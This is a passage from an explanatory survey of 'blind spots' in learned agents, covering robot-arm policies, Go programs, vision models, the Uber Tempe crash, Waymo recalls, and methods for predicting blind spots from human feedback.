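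Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested that connection for six policies by recording where the gripper first closed. When given a new request in a familiar scene, three policies went to where the scene's usual task took place, so the scene determined the movement. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5, went to where the requested object had stood in training, even though it now stood elsewhere. The instruction affected where these three went, but it led them to a memorised place instead of the object's current position.

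This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, who found that π0.5 went to the scene's old target, but the two findings could be compatible. If the old target now stands where the requested object was during training, both shortcuts lead to the same grasp, so counting which objects were grasped cannot distinguish between the shortcuts.

Zhang and colleagues then examined the two routes by which an instruction can influence π0.5's movements. One runs through the image, where the network links an object's name to the patch that shows the object. The other runs directly from the words to the movement. After the target had moved, the unmodified policy reached it in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With every object in its usual place, the policy still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct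 route blocked. This is because both routes then lead to the same spot, which is also why a standard test could not have revealed the conflict between them.

So π0.5 often encodes where the moved object is but goes somewhere else. Whether that counts as a representational blind spot is debatable, since the network contains the distinction but the distinction has too little influence on the choice of action. π0 is a clearer case. Its internal link from name to image did not follow the moved object, and neither block produced a single reach. In π0.5, Zhang and colleagues could strengthen the first route and weaken the second without retraining, which raised task success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%. The same adjustment would not help a network that had lost the distinction, because there would be nothing to amplify.

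### How far newer robot policies have come

By late 2026, not all robot policies still severely neglected instructions and positions. *π0.7* (2026) reports a successor to π0.5 that can follow instructions that go against the habits in its training data. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reaches 45.0% on LIBERO-PRO's moved objects and redirected instructions, compared with 11.0% for π0.5, although the uncertainty about the old instructions affects that baseline too. On LIBERO-Plus, *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall but only 60.9% under changed camera viewpoints.

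To address the cause directly, Singh and Kanjilal generated 132,610 training trajectories with objects and furniture in new places and orientations, and gave the policy an explicit list of detected objects and their positions. The policy averaged 55% success on moved objects and changed tasks. To check that it used the list, they gave each detected object the position of another without changing the camera images. Success in the original scenes fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, whereas a policy that replayed memorised movements would have been unaffected.

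Their results are also evidence against limited capacity as the explanation. The policy has 0.21 billion parameters, while OpenVLA has 7.5 billion and solves none of these tests. Making the part that generates movements three times as large raised the overall score by only 0.01. Together with the image-only experiment, this makes the best-supported explanation that policies learn to ignore instructions, which happens because the demonstrations lack variety. But Singh and Kanjilal changed the data and the inputs together, so we can't tell from their experiment how much each contributed.

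In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a general reasoning model with 27 billion parameters without demonstrations, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it only for finishing the task. It completes 74.4% of standard LIBERO episodes, compared with 96.9% for π0.5. But it completes 57.4% when the instruction names a new task in a familiar scene, and 57.5% when objects have swapped places, against 20.8% for π0.5. Tang and colleagues suggest that the advantage may come from reasoning about the task instead of imitating movements. The two models differ in their use of reasoning and imitation, and also in size and starting point, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible.

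### Four situations and three codes

An agent can also lose a distinction because it has no room for it. Suppose it meets four situations, A to D, that require four different actions, but it has only three internal states, or codes. At least two situations must then share a code, and the agent will act wrongly in one of them. In training, A makes up 60% of steps, B 30%, C 9% and D 1%, and every error carries a penalty of 1. The agent does best if D shares a code with another situation and it takes that situation's action in both, for an average penalty of 0.01 per step.

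After deployment, D makes up 5% of steps, and an error in D adds 100 to the loss. The other three keep their relative frequencies, and an error in any of them still adds 1.

| Situation given up | Loss per step in training | Loss per step in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.01 | 5.00 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The agent that scores nine times better in training does almost 60 times worse in use. With only three codes, some error is unavoidable, but the frequencies and penalties in training determine where it occurs. An engineer could cut most of the loss without a larger agent by penalizing errors in D as heavily in training as they count in use. A fourth code would also help, but the agent would gain only 0.01 per step in training by using it for D. If a larger agent with the same training still makes the error, the cause is neglect rather than limited capacity.

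Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed for communication, describes this trade-off in general. It gives the smallest average number of bits an agent must keep about each situation for its expected loss to stay below a chosen level. With the training frequencies above, acting perfectly takes 1.34 bits per step. Keeping the error rate to 1% takes at least 1.25 bits, and the agent that gives up D keeps 1.27, so its code is close to the best possible for those frequencies.

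Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019) applied the theory to agents in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*. They measured loss by how far the agent's choices depart from an expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. People also seem to simplify a task before they plan. In every such account, the best simplification depends on how often each state occurs and how much loss each error is assigned, and a state the expert never visits has no weight. A well-compressed agent may therefore have dropped exactly the distinctions that its designers forgot to include in the loss.

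### What a vector of fixed length can hold

Modern systems usually describe an input with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, rather than with a code from a countable set. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied what such vectors can represent in search engines, which often give each document and each query one vector and rank documents by the dot product of their vectors with the query's.

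A table of queries against documents can record the correct answers, with +1 for a relevant document and −1 for an irrelevant one. The table's sign rank is the smallest rank of any matrix whose entries have those signs. Weller and colleagues proved that ranking every query's relevant documents above all the others requires vectors with at least as many dimensions as the sign rank minus one. For any fixed vector length, some tables have too high a sign rank, so no choice of vectors can reproduce their answers, however the model is trained.

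They then looked for the limit by experiment. Without using any text, they adjusted the vectors directly to try to make every possible pair of documents the top two for some query. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until the method failed. A curve fitted to the results puts the limit at about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096.

Those figures describe the optimisation method more than they describe a mathematical limit. Four dimensions are enough for all pairs in exact arithmetic. Number the documents 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give document $t$ the vector $(t, t^2, t^3, t^4)$. For documents $a$ and $b$, choose the query vector so that the score of document $t$ is

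$$-(t-a)^2(t-b)^2$$

plus a constant that is the same for every document. Documents $a$ and $b$ then come out on top, and all others score lower. The cost is precision. With 46 documents, some scores differ by 1 while others run into the millions, and the range grows with the fourth power of the number of documents. Capacity therefore depends on how finely a system can use its numbers as well as on how many it has.

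Weller and colleagues also built a test set of simple texts about what people like, with queries such as "Who likes apples?" that each have two correct documents. Leading single-vector models found fewer than a fifth of the correct documents in their top 100 out of 50,000. They also failed to solve a version with only 46 documents. Too few dimensions can't explain that failure, because the fitted curve implies that about 12 would be enough and the models' vectors had up to thousands. Training on similar queries barely helped, so unfamiliar wording isn't a good explanation either. The theorem establishes that capacity limits exist, but the cause of these errors is still unknown.

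### Maps and game boards

Other systems merge states that their training data would have let them separate. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models almost always proposed legal turns, but those trained on shortest routes often failed to distinguish between routes ending at different intersections, where different continuations should be legal.

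Merging intersections had little effect on ordinary routes, but when detours replaced 1% of the turns, the share of valid routes fell from about 99% to roughly two thirds. A model trained on random drives through the same streets separated the intersections almost perfectly and was much more robust to detours. It also had far more data, but training on a set of near-shortest routes about ten times the size of the original brought little improvement, so variety seems to have mattered more than quantity. The evidence points to gaps in the training data, since the same kind of network could represent the map when its data covered it.

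A follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), found that a model of the board game Othello ignored some differences between boards. The model had learned to predict legal moves from the sequence of earlier moves. When the researchers trained it further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one. Boards with the same legal moves are interchangeable for the original task, so merging them does no harm there. Merging them becomes harmful when a new task depends on the colour of a particular disc.

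### Go programs that misjudge a ring of stones

The best Go programs play far above human level and receive the whole board as input. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo, a leading open-source program, which won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The opponent lets KataGo surround a small group of stones with a large ring, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe and doesn't try to rescue it until capture is unavoidable. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the technique and used it to win without computer help during play.

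KataGo can see every stone on the board, so no feature is missing from its input. One early hypothesis was that its convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points step by step, might lose track of a group of stones that loops back on itself. Another possible cause is a lack of training data, since such rings are rare in the games KataGo plays against itself.

Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested both ideas in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* A version of KataGo trained on such positions resisted the original attack but lost 91% of its games to a newly trained attacker. After repeated rounds of attack and retraining, the program still lost 81% of games to a new attacker. The researchers also built a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. An attacker beat it in 78% of games, so the weakness does not require a convolutional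 network. Training data plays a part, since examples stop known attacks, but by 2024 no defence had enabled the programs to handle rings in general, and the underlying cause was still unknown.

### Simple visual distinctions

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have had trouble with differences that people see at a glance. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) collected pairs of clearly different images to which CLIP, an image encoder that many of these models used, gave nearly the same vector. One image might show a dog facing left and the other a dog facing right. GPT-4V answered correctly for both images in 38.7% of pairs, while people did so in 95.7%. CLIP learns by matching images to captions, which seldom mention such details, so it may not have learned to represent them.

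It can't be the whole explanation. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared several vision-language models with their own image encoders on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between images. Reading the answer directly from the encoder's output worked much better than asking the full model. For those tasks, the encoder had kept the information and the language part failed to use it, much as in π0.5. *VipAct* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues) gave GPT-4o and other models of its generation specialised tools for detecting objects, estimating depth and comparing images. The resulting system outperformed earlier methods on every task tested, including the paired images.

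These results are from models that are now old. GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, can control a simulated robot arm from camera images without a separate object detector. Tang and colleagues report that it completes 80.6% of LIBERO episodes at its highest reasoning setting. It could not do this without locating objects fairly accurately. But LIBERO doesn't contain pairs of images chosen to look alike to an encoder, so this score doesn't show whether newer models still confuse such pairs.

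## Documented failures of driverless cars

Investigators can't rerun a fatal crash the way researchers can repeat a robot-arm test with a different instruction, so they have to rely on the car's own logs, which companies rarely publish. One exception is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The report reconstructs second by second how a car's software represented a woman the car was about to hit.

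### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 mph. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car struck her at 39 mph and killed her. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in emergencies, but she was looking down until about a second before the impact.

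The car carried lidar, which measures distances with laser light, along with radars and cameras, and it reported no sensor failures. Its software assigned each detected object to one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It predicted each object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. It assigned no goal to objects in the class "other" and treated them as standing still. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored the positions it had recorded before the change.

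| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
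| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car detected the woman in time and tracked her until the crash, but it did not predict that she would walk into its path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Each time the software changed her class, it treated her as a new object with no history. When a class lasted long enough to build up some history, the software combined that history with the usual goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane with the traffic. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

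### How far Tempe fits the definition

Much of this is state aliasing. The software gave the same description to a woman walking across the road and a car driving along the next lane, though only the first calls for braking. The sensors had supplied her earlier positions, which would have distinguished the two, but the software discarded them. In many of the aliasing problems described earlier, by contrast, memory cannot help because the agent never registered a difference.

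The software gave a pedestrian away from a crosswalk no goal, so it did not expect anyone to cross there. According to the NTSB, it could still predict a crossing from the person's measured velocity if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but in this case it never classified the woman as one. In one passage, the investigators attribute the misclassification to the missing crosswalk. In their analysis, however, they write that the system could identify pedestrians, and they attribute the failure to the general difficulty of identifying objects. It is therefore unclear whether the place where she crossed kept the software from recognising her or only from predicting her path.

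Other parts of the case fit the idea of a blind spot less well. An agent with a blind spot is usually steadily confident, but here the software kept changing the class it assigned, a sign that something was wrong. It had no rule for slowing down when it could not settle on a class. The missing distinction also came from rules that engineers had written, whereas the car in the ambulance example learned its policy in a simulator. Because a rule applies every time, the omission was systematic almost by definition. The omission seldom led to harm, though. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, yet none of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that the NTSB lists involved a car hitting a pedestrian. The software may usually have recognised these people, or the operators may have braked.

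A missing distinction does not explain the last 1.2 seconds before the collision. By then the software had detected an obstacle in the car's path and was treating the situation as an emergency. Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software would brake as hard as it was allowed to only if this could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer do so, and the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually.

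That rule may have mattered as much as the misclassification. Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on and with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car began braking 1.4 seconds before the time of the actual impact, hardly earlier than when Uber's software had recognised the danger. It missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

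The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than either fault, as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It listed Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor and, in a separate finding, criticised the company for not managing the software's known limits.

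Uber then changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake immediately even when braking can only make a collision less severe. When the company simulated the crash with the newer software, the car recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. But because the new version classified her correctly from the start, the simulation could not show whether keeping her history would have saved her if the software had misclassified her again.

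### Waymo and stopped school buses

The more recent cases involve Waymo, the leading operator of driverless taxis in the United States, and they are harder to interpret because there is no public log like the one from Tempe. On 17 October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened a federal investigation (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA told Waymo in a letter that it opened the investigation after a Waymo car came out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, described the incident as an "edge case".

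It was one of many such incidents. In December Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars and described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had correctly stopped or begun to stop for the bus. But Waymo had also designed them not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses, so a waiting car could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drive on to clear the road. This feature was old, but it caused trouble only after a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions.

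The car had detected the bus and reacted to it, but then misjudged what the bus was doing. The software sometimes mistook a bus that was letting children on for one that needed room to pass, which calls for the opposite action. This looks like aliasing, except that the lights and the stop arm distinguish the two cases, and Waymo doesn't state whether the software had lost track of those signals or gave them too little weight. The fix suggests it gave them too little weight. In the new version, getting out of the way no longer takes priority over waiting for a bus with its signals on, and that rule works only if the car detects the signals. If that inference is right, the failure was mostly a planning fault triggered by a wrong prediction.

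Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that by late January the Austin school district had documented 23 violations and Atlanta's schools nine. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of the recall because most known incidents happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

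At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. It then sent a remote helper in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

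A camera on the bus records the same offence as in the autumn, a car that stops and then moves off too early. This time, however, the software had identified the distinction that mattered and sent a query about it to a person, who answered wrongly. A count of violations therefore can't show whether the November repair worked.

### Closed lanes, patrol cars and a hidden officer

Waymo began offering freeway rides in 2025. Pierre Kreitmann, a software director at the company, said at the time that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, and both soon caused problems.

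In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a lane and entered active roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs. It says the software in the Bay Area cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, did not recognise the construction zone, or both.

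The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of closures planned by road authorities. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

The error recurred in the autumn. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong about Waymo's next recall, reports that eight cars failed to correctly recognise lanes closed off by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could drive on freeways, but three days later three more cars drove into marked construction areas.

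Also on 6 November, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars during a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down. No public document describes what the car registered. The software may have registered a few slow vehicles with gaps between them and had no way to represent them as a moving barrier, which would be a clear example of a blind spot.

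California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited the traffic break and an incident in which three cars entered a closure on Route 101. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) dates the Route 101 incident to 5 November. The department said these incidents came after the corrective measures taken after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Before the cars can return, Waymo has to show that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company also stopped its freeway rides in other states.

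On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. The first, for the closed freeway lanes, has an interim remedy, but Waymo was still working on the permanent one, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The second recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand, and it is the clearest case of aliasing among Waymo's failures. In May a car recognised an officer's signal to stop at a junction and stopped. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and once the junction looked clear, the car moved off and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Waymo found that the software did not reliably keep obeying an officer's command while the officer was out of sight. A junction with a hidden officer and a junction with no officer look alike in the current camera image, but a car that remembers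 the signal can tell them apart. As in Tempe, the sensors had supplied the missing information a few seconds earlier. Waymo completed the update on 6 November, so there has been little time to see whether the error recurs.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

The "and/or" in Waymo's June filing covers two different faults. If the software did not recognise the row of cones, its representation lacked a distinction it needed. If it recognised the cones but ranked some other hazard higher, its representation was adequate but its priorities were wrong. Both faults would look the same to a bystander, who would see a car drive between cones at speed.

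Passengers can't tell what caused the error either. One man whose Waymo drove through a construction zone in May told CBS News that there were signs and lights, with police in the distance, and that the car sped up. The car may have failed to recognise the zone, or it may have been getting away from something its software ranked as more dangerous.

The most direct test would be to repair one fault and see whether the error persists. Waymo repaired recognition and priorities together, which is sensible for safety, but when the error returned in the autumn it was unclear which repair had fallen short. The account of the November filing describes another failure of recognition, which is probably the best evidence that the closed-lane problem is at least partly representational. But "recognise" is vague. The software may have missed the cones, in which case better cone detection would fix the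 problem. It may instead have detected every cone without representing the row as the edge of a closed lane, and better detection would not fix that.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" after it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The fault is in how the car responds to a flood it has detected. Without this description, a video of a taxi driving into deep water would look like proof that the car could not recognise a flood.

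Statistical methods can separate some of these causes when the same actor has many recorded choices, but the public record of the freeway entries covers only about two dozen events and includes no logs.

### How a safe average hides a repeated error

Waymo's overall safety record is good. The company's own comparison shows 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes over its driverless miles than with human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though the number of accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

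The cars also do well in some situations that people find hard. In January 2026, a child in Santa Monica ran into the road from behind a double-parked car. Waymo reports that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and estimates from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. She had minor injuries. Federal investigators are examining, among other things, whether the car was driving appropriately for a school area. The child was in a blind spot only in the everyday sense, because the parked car blocked the view of her. Waymo says its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge.

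A systematic error hardly affects such an average if the situation is rare. Suppose that people have 100 injury crashes in 100 million miles and driverless cars have 18, which is 82% fewer. Now suppose that 10,000 of those miles run past freeway closures, and that the driverless cars crash there 100 times as often as people do. On those miles people would have 0.01 crashes and the driverless cars would have one. The total for the driverless cars rises from 18 to about 19, and their advantage falls from 82% to 81%. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 82%.)

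The real effect on the average was even smaller, because none of the 11 entries into closed lanes in the autumn caused a collision, and neither did any of the school-bus incidents in the first recall. In an injury rate, they all look the same as safe driving. The lack of collisions was partly luck, since a closed lane may have workers in it one night and be empty the next.

Per-mile averages also don't show how errors cluster. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably read it correctly, but Waymo's cars run the same software, and on 18 May seven of them entered closed lanes. To judge this risk, a regulator needs to know how often the cars enter a closed lane when they encounter one. That rate can't be calculated from Waymo's June filing, which gives the number of entries but not the number of closures the cars handled correctly.

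## Learning to predict blind spots from human feedback

With a record of a car's correct decisions as well as its errors, one can estimate how often it goes wrong in each kind of situation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues built a method on this idea in 2018 and extended it in 2020. The agent learns a policy in simulation, and then an oracle labels a limited number of its choices in the real world as acceptable or unacceptable. An algorithm combines the labels for each agent state into an estimate of whether that state is a blind spot. A classifier extends these estimates to states without labels, and the agent asks for help when the classifier's output crosses a threshold.

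### A forerunner for classifiers

Lakkaraju and colleagues had already used an oracle to search for the confident errors of image and text classifiers. Their procedure works without access to the classifier's training data or inner workings. It groups test cases with similar features and confidence scores, then treats the choice between groups as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which the reward from each option has to be learned by trying it. At each step it picks a group, draws a random case from it and asks the oracle for the true label. Each error found earns a reward, and each query carries a small penalty. The procedure favours groups that have yielded high rewards and groups that it has rarely tried.

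In one test, the researchers built the classifier from their own example, trained on no dogs except black ones. The search could query a fifth of the new pictures that the classifier confidently labelled as cats. Most of its queries were about groups such as white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and fewer were about white cats, which were in the training data. The search also did better than querying the pictures least like the training data, even though that strategy requires access to the training data.

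Ramakrishnan and colleagues give three reasons why this search cannot be applied directly to an agent that acts. An oracle can label any picture in any order, but an agent reaches a state only through earlier actions, so the states with labels depend on who chose those actions. A picture has one correct label, while several actions may be acceptable in the same state. Some real-world mistakes are also catastrophic, so missing a rare blind spot can do far more harm than a false alarm.

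### Two kinds of noise and five kinds of feedback

The oracle judges real states, but the agent can only attach each judgement to its own merged state. If the oracle watches the car drive on in front of nine white vans and one ambulance, the agent gets nine "acceptable" labels and one "unacceptable" label for what it represents as a single situation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this state representation noise. They count an agent state as a blind spot if even one of the real states it covers is bad, so a single "unacceptable" label is enough to identify one. "Acceptable" labels can't prove that a state is safe, however many there are, because the next white vehicle may be an ambulance.

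Action mismatch noise arises when the agent watches the oracle perform the task and compares the oracle's actions with those it would have chosen. A match shows that the agent's choice was acceptable, but a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean it was wrong. If a human driver overtakes a lorry and a self-driving car would have stayed behind it, both choices may be fine. An agent that counts every mismatch as an error will mark many safe states as blind spots.

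The papers compare five kinds of feedback. All of them contain state representation noise.

| Feedback | How the states arise | What the agent finds out | Mismatch noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, direct feedback | Random draw | Whether its action is acceptable | No |
| Random states, mismatches | Random draw | Whether the oracle would act the same way | Yes |
| Demonstrations | The oracle performs the task | Whether the oracle acts the same way | Yes |
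| Reviewed demonstrations | The oracle performs the task, then judges the agent's choice at every mismatch | Whether its action is acceptable | No |
| Corrections | The agent acts until the oracle stops it | Whether its action is acceptable | No |

The random draws serve only as a comparison, since nobody can place a car in randomly chosen traffic situations. Of the realistic options, demonstrations usually take less human effort, because corrections require a person to watch the agent constantly.

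### Combining contradictory labels

Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the Dawid-Skene algorithm instead of a majority vote, which would call the state with nine vans and one ambulance safe. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presented the algorithm for patient records, in which observers make errors and nobody knows the true answer. The algorithm estimates the error rates and the true answers together.

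In the blind-spot version, each labelled agent state $i$ belongs to an unknown class $j$, either "safe" or "blind spot". It has $n_{im}$ labels of type $m$, either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Let $\alpha_j$ be the share of states in class $j$, and let $\Psi_{jm}$ be the probability that a label for a state in class $j$ is of type $m$. If an engineer knew these numbers, Bayes' rule would give the probability that state $i$ is in class $j$:

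$$L_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_j \prod_m \Psi_{jm}^{\,n_{im}}}{\sum_q \alpha_q \prod_m \Psi_{qm}^{\,n_{im}}} .$$

If the engineer instead knew the probabilities $L_{ij}$ for all $N$ labelled states, the other numbers would follow by counting:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i L_{ij}, \qquad \Psi_{jm} = \frac{\sum_i L_{ij}\, n_{im}}{\sum_{m'}\sum_i L_{ij}\, n_{im'}} .$$

The engineer knows neither, so the algorithm first guesses that the probability of a state being a blind spot is the share of its labels that are "unacceptable". It calculates $\alpha$ and $\Psi$ from these probabilities, uses $\alpha$ and $\Psi$ to recalculate $L$, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. Statisticians call this expectation maximization (EM).

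Without mismatch noise, a safe state never receives an "unacceptable" label, so the algorithm can fix that probability at zero. Suppose that 10% of states are blind spots and that a quarter of the labels in them are "unacceptable". After $k$ "acceptable" labels and no others, the probability that a state is a blind spot is

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.75^{k}}{0.1\times 0.75^{k}+0.9} .$$

This is 5.9% after two labels and 0.6% after ten, and it never reaches zero.

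The calculation assumes that all blind spots produce "unacceptable" labels at the same rate. If the agent errs in only 1% of the real situations behind a blind spot, as with rare ambulances, ten "acceptable" labels should lower the probability of a blind spot only from 10% to 9.1%, but the algorithm would still lower it to 0.6%. It will therefore tend to overlook blind spots that seldom cause an error, however serious the error.

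The algorithm also needs several labels for the same state to estimate both how common blind spots are and how often the agent errs in them. Suppose each state had just one label and 2.5% of all labels were "unacceptable". The data would fit equally well if 10% of states were blind spots and the agent erred in them a quarter of the time, or if 5% were blind spots and it erred half the time.

With mismatch noise, an "unacceptable" label no longer proves that a state is a blind spot. Suppose again that 10% of states are blind spots, and that mismatches make up 25% of the labels in blind spots and 5% in safe states. A state with one mismatch in ten labels then has a 6% chance of being a blind spot, and a state with three has a 73% chance. If the ten labels came from one ambulance and nine vans that the agent can't tell apart, the single mismatch would probably be mistaken for a harmless difference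 in driving style.

### From estimates to requests for help

The next step has to cover states the oracle did not label. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. Its inputs are the agent's own features. Training gives more weight to examples the aggregation step was more confident about.

Blind spots are usually rare, so a classifier can be accurate without detecting any. If 3% of states are blind spots, a classifier that labels every state safe is right 97% of the time. The method therefore duplicates blind-spot examples until both classes are equally common. The classifier can then no longer get high accuracy by labeling every state safe, but it overestimates the probability of a blind spot because half of its training examples are blind spots.

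To correct for this, the method sets aside 30% of the data before the duplication. It then chooses the threshold so that the share of these states classified as blind spots matches the share estimated earlier. If that estimate is 10% and the set contains 1,000 states, about 100 states with the highest probabilities are classified as blind spots. An estimate that is too low makes the agent ask too rarely, even if the classifier ranks the states perfectly. The choice of threshold also doesn't depend on how much harm an error would do, although Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that an engineer could adjust it where errors do more harm than questions.

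### Tests in two video games

In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen while fruit falls from the top. It represents the game with three numbers: the horizontal position of the paddle and the two coordinates of the fruit. In the simulator, the reward grows as the paddle gets closer to the fruit. In the version that stands for the real world, the left half of the screen works the same way, but some of the fruit on the right is bad. When the fruit is bad, the agent earns more by staying away and receives a penalty of 100 for being directly underneath.

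In Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes. In the simulator, it learns to fly high and swoop down to the gaps. The other version includes copper pipes, where heavy wind makes flying high dangerous, and doing so again brings a penalty of 100. The agent cannot observe what a pipe is made of.

The oracle is a computer program that has access to the true action values. A strict oracle accepts only the best action. A lenient oracle rejects only about the worst 5% of possible mistakes in Catcher and about the worst 30% in Flappy Bird.

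Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured the classifier with the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged states that really are blind spots, with recall, the share of blind spots that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1. These are the scores in Catcher on states for which the oracle had given no labels:

| Feedback | Strict oracle | Lenient oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, direct feedback | 0.99 | 0.70 |
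| Random states, mismatches | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Corrections | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Demonstrations | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The choice of states mattered more than the noise in the labels. Random states with noisy labels gave a much better classifier than corrections, even though corrections have no mismatch noise. A skilled demonstrator moves away from bad fruit early, so the agent gets no labels for positions close to it. Corrections from a lenient oracle do better because the agent can approach the fruit before the oracle stops it. A strict oracle stops the agent at its first departure from the best action, so its corrections cover mostly the same states as its demonstrations.

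The aggregation step helped most with random states, where it clearly beat both a majority vote and a classifier trained on the raw labels. With demonstrations from a lenient oracle, it did no better than a majority vote.

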